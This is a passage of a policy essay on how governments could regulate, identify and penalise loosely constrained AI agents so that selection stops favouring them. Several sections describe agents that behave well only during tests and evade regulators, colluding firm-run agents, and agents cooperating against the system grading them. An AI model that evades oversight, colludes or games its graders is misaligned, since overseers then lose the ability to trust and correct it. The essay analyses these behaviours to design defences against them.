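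To remove a harmful type of agent already in use in its economy, a government would have to interrupt the services that agent provides, and it could not avoid this disruption by halting only research. If another state used threats to demand the removal, the government would find it hardest to comply where selection had gone furthest, because its economy would depend most on the agents there.

### What a frightened government could do

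In an emergency, a government may have more control over AI projects than its formal powers suggest. Data centres are large buildings that need electricity, cooling and a steady supply of parts. A state can cut off their power, station guards at their doors or forbid them to operate without a licence. AI companies have no armies, and a government can seize their managers' homes and passports. If officials believed a foreign attack was days away, they would probably take such steps without waiting for an auditor's report.

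Governments also gain powers after a scare. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents as a response to the Medicare incident. The incident's direct effects were minor, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it "completely unacceptable". The regulator could penalise companies that refused independent checks or failed to report security incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials also recommended considering a new offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

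That is evidence that some governments can act despite competition, contrary to what the argument from selection might suggest. It is also evidence that they act slowly, since the announcement came almost five months after the breach and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections in which a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so a government that began writing its laws at the first warning might finish too late.

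A president who acts without a clear law risks being overruled in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in less than two months the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. An AI company could bring a similar case, and a foreign rival that followed American politics would know that. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing a law that said when a president may close a data centre and for how long.

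Existing law may give the US government some control over these projects. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government that wants to build superintelligence to use it. In 2023, President Biden used the act in an order requiring developers to report very large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could restore such reporting quickly, but it would help only if officials knew how to interpret the reports and had the authority to act on them.

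Countries lack the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let them stop dangerous AI work when they decide to. Barnett and Scher propose building these arrangements, which they call an "Off Switch", in advance. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they do not think the present light-touch approach can last. But they leave many of the details as research questions, such as what to do in an AI emergency and how to check that known chips are not being used to violate a halt.

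Such arrangements would also make threats between states more credible, because each government could show that it could comply. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to stabilize the standoff. A joint switch would let two governments stop a project together instead of one attacking it. Both would have to trust that nobody could use the switch to gain an ordinary commercial or military advantage.

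A government that fears a rival might use its emergency powers to seize chips for its own project rather than to restrain its companies, especially if its leaders thought they could finish before anyone stopped them. Deterrence favours closing projects only if the government fears sabotage more than falling behind and believes that its rival has stopped too.

These powers are also much better suited to laboratories than to the market. A government can close a data centre in a day if it is willing to accept the damage, but it has no way to recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

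## Rules that change which agents succeed, and what deterrence could add

A government that cannot recall an agent can still make it less attractive to future buyers. Firms keep, copy or drop agents for commercial reasons, so a law that drives customers away from loosely constrained agents directly lowers those agents' fitness. Deterrence between states affects fitness only indirectly, through the competition surrounding those firms.

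In 2023, Hendrycks recommended regulating AI the way governments regulate aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft's design before it enters service in the United States, and updates its rules as it learns. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. The agency learned many of its lessons from crashes, but Hendrycks wanted AI rules in place before accidents happened. A firm can loosen an approved agent's limits with a one-sentence instruction, while an airline cannot redesign an approved aircraft overnight, so regulators would also have to detect agents in use whose limits had been loosened.

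### How often must a regulator catch them?

In the example of 80 strict and 20 loose deployments, each loose one leaves 1.2 successors a round for every one that a strict deployment leaves. Suppose a regulator catches a share d of the loose agents in each round and withdraws them before anyone copies them. The rest still leave 1.2 successors, so the average is 1.2 × (1 − d). Selection reverses when that average falls below 1:

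1.2 × (1 − d) < 1, so d > 1/6

The regulator can miss most loose agents and still succeed. If it catches 25% of them each round, they leave 0.9 successors on average, and their share falls from 20% to 8% in ten rounds. If loose agents left 1.5 successors when none were caught, the regulator would have to catch more than a third of them to stop them spreading. Mistakes also raise the detection rate it needs. If it wrongly withdraws 5% of strict agents in the first example, it has to catch about 21% of loose ones.

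This calculation assumes that all loose agents are equally easy to catch, which Hendrycks gives good reasons to doubt. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because some people behave well only when they might be caught. Volkswagen programmed cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests. An AI agent might likewise recognise a test and follow the rules only until it ends.

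Suppose 2 of the 20 loose agents can do this and the regulator never catches them, while it catches 25% of the other 18 each round:

| Round | Loose agents it can catch | Loose agents that evade it | Loose share | Caught per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 | 2 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 19% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 77 | 50% | 0.5 |

The number of loose agents roughly quadruples while the regulator's catches fall by almost nine tenths, so the fall could be mistaken for success. Checking agents' real work at unpredictable times would help. So would tools that examine a model's inner workings. Hendrycks recommends these tools because behavioural tests alone cannot remove deception, although he expects selection to produce agents that evade the tools too.

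### Finding the owner

To withdraw an agent, a regulator first has to find out whose it is. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

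*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this kind of problem the "legal attribution gap". For every act, the law needs to establish which person or company the agent was acting for, whether the agent had authority, and who must pay for any harm. Courts can take years to settle these questions, while an agent may act thousands of times a day.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier tied to a legal entity with people behind it. Agents would normally refuse to trade with agents without one. An identifier doesn't have to reveal the owner to everyone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person who controls it, so that investigators could trace a scam. It also proposes certifying agents' behaviour.

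Identifiers let agents keep a reputation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes digital credentials that work like licences. A marketplace could sign a record that a seller's agent had completed its jobs, and a later buyer could check the signature. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, and the law could forbid dealing with unregistered agents.

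Revocation could also subject agents to a shared verdict. In Brennan and colleagues' model, agents that always put the task first do best when each customer judges only its own copy, but die out when one bad verdict applies to every copy. A regulator would be giving such a shared verdict if it revoked the credentials of every agent with the same faulty set-up.

Revocation does little, however, if the owner can immediately register a replacement. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one person could create many false identities, and suggest requiring proof for some purposes that a real and unique person stands behind an agent. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports a similar warning from two researchers that such companies could have corporate rights while escaping accountability by cloning themselves.

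### Duties and who pays

Once the law provides a way to identify an agent's owner, it also needs rules for what the agent may do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that agents have a duty to take reasonable care not to harm the public, a duty not to lie, and a duty of loyalty to their users, which includes keeping them informed and not serving conflicting interests. Much existing law depends on intent, which is hard to apply to software, so Hendrycks and colleagues would judge agents by their actions. They would also hold agents to a stricter standard of honesty than people, partly because testers can check more easily whether an AI system has lied than whether a person has.

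The loose agent in Hendrycks's example breaks the law for its user's benefit. The duty of care to the public would count against such an agent, and the people that duty protects are usually not the agent's customers. The duty of loyalty would not stop it, and a market that rewarded only loyalty might even favour it.

A legal duty affects which agents succeed only if breaking it is penalized. Suppose a firm gains 100 each time its agent breaks the law, and the chance of being caught is 25%. A fine has to exceed 400 to make this unprofitable. If the agent belongs to a company with only 200 in assets, the company can lose no more than 200, so its expected loss is 50 and breaking the law is still profitable.

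Collateral would close this gap by making the company deposit 400 before its agent could start work. Insurance could also help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest both. An insurer that could tell strict agents from loose ones would charge more for the loose ones every year, even in years when nobody caught them. Otherwise, it would charge everyone the same, and firms with strict agents would pay for the harm done by loose ones.

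Arbel and colleagues propose using selection to get AI-run companies to obey the law. People would own each company, called an "A-corp", and AI agents would run it. The company could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and a digital certificate would tie each of its acts to its owners. The agents would need the company's money to buy computing power. If they gave control to other agents with different goals, or lost too many lawsuits, the company would run out of money and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to obey the law even if none of their agents has that goal.

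That conclusion depends on detection, as fines do, because an A-corp that harms people unnoticed keeps the profit and can expand. Arbel and colleagues would also start with limited liability, which normally protects an owner's other assets, but would reconsider if experience showed that owners should pay more. People would own A-corps, but AI agents would control the companies' property. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against giving AI systems property rights because software can multiply much faster than people can.

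Some businesses would use registered agents voluntarily, since customers like to know whom they can sue. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, money launderers prefer anonymous partners, and many honest businesses would rather not pay for checks. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to verify the registration, perhaps starting with high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

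### Rules that agents can ignore

Writing a duty into an agent's instructions is much easier than enforcing it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the two in a simulated market. Two AI agents ran competing firms and repeatedly decided how much of several products to sell. They could profit at customers' expense by dividing the products between them instead of competing. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion, and published penalties that a separate program imposed when the market results showed signs of collusion.

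Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with penalties. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. The program never altered the agents' decisions, so they changed their behaviour in response to the penalties. Nobody replaced colluding agents with copies of honest ones, so this was adaptation within a run and not selection. The ban's result still suggests that a duty in an agent's instructions may have little effect when the agent gains by breaking it.

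A penalty can also change traits the rule-makers never thought about. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalised agents for each piece of text, accuracy collapsed too. Across the 1,751 agents in their experiment, the correlation between accuracy and the amount of text was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. A tax on computing power could similarly favour agents that skip safety checks. Regulators would have to keep measuring the behaviour they care about, even when a rule targets something else.

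### Could AI agents police one another?

People cannot review every act of millions of agents, so the agents may have to do some of the enforcement. Hendrycks's version of this idea is the "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective that holds a monopoly on legitimate force. Hendrycks borrows the mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early human groups kept bullies in check by banding together against them. Weapons helped by letting a weak person defeat a strong one. AI agents with different goals could likewise combine, with human help, against any agent that tried to dominate or exploit the others, so that selfish behaviour would bring losses instead of growth.

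Hendrycks wants developers to build the means for such cooperation early, because unsafe designs are hard to change later. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and engineers have been patching it for decades. He also describes serious risks:

- **Concentrated power:** The alliance is useless if one agent is stronger than all the others combined.
- **Collusion:** Agents that can cooperate against a selfish agent can also cooperate against people.
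- **Dependence:** People would have to remain useful to the alliance, although they may have little to offer advanced AI systems. Developers could make the agents depend on human wellbeing, but selection would favour agents that escaped this dependence.

The evidence so far gives some support to these worries. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had groups of agents design rules for a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In 30 trials, groups that discussed their own rules never proposed punishing anyone, preferring contribution targets and statements of ideals. An automated search that designed rules from outside the group did find a punishment rule, which told players to pay one token to penalise anyone who gave less than the maximum. In Google DeepMind's mathematics test, the agents that protested against cheating could not stop it. In the Hugging Face incident,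 agents cooperated effectively against the system grading them.

An alliance that works under human authority seems more promising. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI overseers would flag suspicious transactions, a second automated system could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. All three would rely on records that agents could not alter. People, rather than the agents, would set the penalties, but the overseers would still have to be trustworthy. If firms could choose their own overseers, the market might favour lenient ones.

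### Laws in force

The European Union can already act against the models behind many agents. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover foreign companies that sell models there.

The Act covers almost the opposite of what deterrence does. Deterrence is aimed at research inside laboratories, while the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But the Commission's powers over models can't reliably single out loose agents, because strict agents may run on the same model and restricting it would remove both. As with an attack on a data centre, selection does not change if both kinds lose the same share.

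The law covers agents themselves less fully. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. It noted that the AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. Besides voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord, the American government favours lawsuits over new rules. Yet experts doubt that existing American law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Congress was still drafting bills in October. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found important gaps, especially for the companies that develop the models.

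Courts and legislators have closed some of these gaps. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users know they should check what AI tells them (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Since January 2026, a California law has prevented companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. An EU directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to make software producers liable for defective products even when the producers were not at fault. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that loses business to a competitor's lawbreaking agent would get nothing.

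These laws penalise some harmful behaviour, but none gives a regulator a list of the agents in use or a routine way to withdraw those that are poorly controlled.

### Agents beyond a law's reach

Even a good law covers only some agents. Others run in countries without such a law, on private computers with open-weight models, or in armed forces, which the AI Act exempts. Let u be the share of all deployments beyond the regulator's reach. If the regulator catches 25% of the loose agents it can reach, loose agents leave on average 1.2 × (1 − 0.25 × (1 − u)) successors. The rule stops working when a third of deployments are out of reach:

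1.2 × (1 − 0.25 × 2/3) = 1

Better detection allows the rule to tolerate a larger gap:

| Loose agents caught per round, within reach | Largest share of deployments that can lie beyond reach |
|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 83% |

The table is based on the assumption that firms everywhere copy from the same pool of agents. If the markets are separate, a law can work at home whatever happens abroad. Suppose a quarter of deployments lie beyond the law's reach and nobody copies agents across the border. After ten rounds, the share of loose agents has fallen to 8% where the law applies and risen to 61% elsewhere. A country could protect its own market by admitting only agents with valid credentials, but it would have to keep doing so as the agents abroad became looser.

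Computing power is concentrated enough that laws in a few countries could have a large effect. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has 72% of it and China about 10%. If agents were distributed the same way, an American law with 25% detection would leave 28% of deployments out of reach, just inside the limit, and the loose share would fall from 20% to 15% in twenty rounds. With an equally effective law in China too, it would fall to 9%. International agreement would help, but by this rough estimate the United States could reverse selection alone, without threatening other states.

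Countries could extend a law's reach by agreeing to accept each other's registrations. Arbel and colleagues point out that a company registered in Delaware might deal with Singapore, Germany and Brazil in one day. They suggest that countries recognise foreign A-corps that meet minimum standards, and cite the Basel Accords, which set common standards for banks.

### What inspectors could see

Deterrence might help bring about such agreements by giving states a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these inspections with the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. A government that had already opened its data centres to inspectors might find it easier to accept rules on agents too.

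The inspections would reveal little about agents in use. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose might report only whether a site was creating new destabilising models. A data centre could pass inspection while running a million loose agents. An agent told not to break the law and one told not to get caught breaking it can run on the same chips and use almost the same electricity.

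Chip tracking has the same limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to record shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers. These measures show where agents could be running, but not how they behave.

That information could still make a rule on agents easier to enforce. If the law required large data centres to refuse agents without identifiers, regulators could use chip records to find the data centres they need to check. Arbel and colleagues expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing power when sellers can choose registered customers with enforceable contracts. Chip tracking could reduce the share of deployments beyond the rule's reach, though it would miss small models running on ordinary office computers.

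Governments could also check each other's enforcement with few tests. Suppose a country says it has almost eliminated loose agents, but at least 5% of its agents are loose. A random sample of 59 agents would have at least a 95% chance of including a loose one, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. The inspectors would need a complete register to sample from and a test that loose agents could not recognise. They would also need access to foreign firms' private instructions, which those firms would resist as commercial espionage.

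Sampling of this kind can show that a law is failing, but it catches too few agents to enforce it. If a country had 100 million agents, a regulator using random tests would have to test 25 million of them each round to catch a quarter of the loose ones. Only automated monitoring inside the country could work at that scale, and a foreign power cannot put it in place by threatening a data centre.

### A threat over lax rules

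If a state threatened sabotage to make a rival pass and enforce a law on agents, the rival would have little reason to believe the threat. The threat would at least have a clear recipient, because a government can change its laws even though it cannot choose every firm's agent.

Suppose lax rules abroad do a state 5 units of harm a year, and retaliation for an attack would do it 60. The attack would have to end the lax rules for more than 12 years to be worthwhile. The rival could also pass a strict law and barely enforce it, and the threatening state would then have to decide whether weak enforcement justified an attack. An attack might also disrupt the everyday services that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare.

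A threat would be more believable if another country's agents were causing serious harm across the border. If they repeatedly hacked a state's hospitals, that state would have victims, evidence and a reason to act quickly. It might threaten to disable the agents responsible or the servers they ran on. This could make the other government control agents that attack foreigners, but it would do nothing about those that quietly cheat customers at home.

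Refusing market access is a more credible penalty for lax rules. The EU has done this in aviation since 2006 by keeping a list of airlines that may not fly there, and it sometimes bans every airline from a country whose authorities cannot supervise them properly. A similar list for AI agents would take customers away from the agents that a lax government had failed to check. The EU would lose some cheap services, but it would not risk a war.

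A state's bargaining power is also limited. If it used the threat of sabotage to demand both laboratory inspections and rules on agents, it might have to give up some of one to get the other. If it feared a recursion more than selection pressure among agents, it would probably give up the rules on agents.

### Do rules handicap those who adopt them?

A country that regulates agents may fall behind one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that overly restrictive laws could weaken a country's economy and therefore its security. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) puts the point in evolutionary terms by extending the Price equation to institutions. Rules shape which behaviour spreads inside organisations, but the rules themselves also spread or disappear depending on how well those organisations do. So a law that restrained loose agents could lose out to weaker laws elsewhere.

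The handicap depends partly on where the law applies. If it covers every agent sold in a country, foreign and domestic suppliers face the same costs there. Exporters are less protected. A furniture maker that uses strict agents may pay more for design and logistics than a foreign competitor that uses loose ones, and customs officers cannot tell which kind a company used by inspecting its furniture.

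How hard a rule is to keep also depends on whom it protects. Rules that protect customers can pay for themselves, because people will buy more from agents they trust. When a rule protects outsiders, the firm gives up a profit and its customers may not notice any benefit, so the rule is harder to keep. Such rules are also the ones most needed against the loose agent in Hendrycks's example.

Countries could reduce the handicap by agreeing that a law would take effect only when enough of them had joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change came into force only after at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of greenhouse gas emissions, had ratified it. An agreement on agents could take effect once its members hosted two thirds of all deployments, the share that a regulator with 25% detection needs to reach. The drawback is that loose agents would keep spreading until then.

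Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar collective problem in deciding how far to separate an economy of AI agents from the human one. Many people's choices determine the degree of separation, and no single actor controls it. They recommend supervised trials on limited tasks, such as managing a campus's energy use or a city's delivery vehicles. A trial could show how burdensome a rule is before a whole country adopts it.

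Deterrence could make governments more willing to accept the remaining cost, because slower AI adoption would then threaten some of their income but not their survival.
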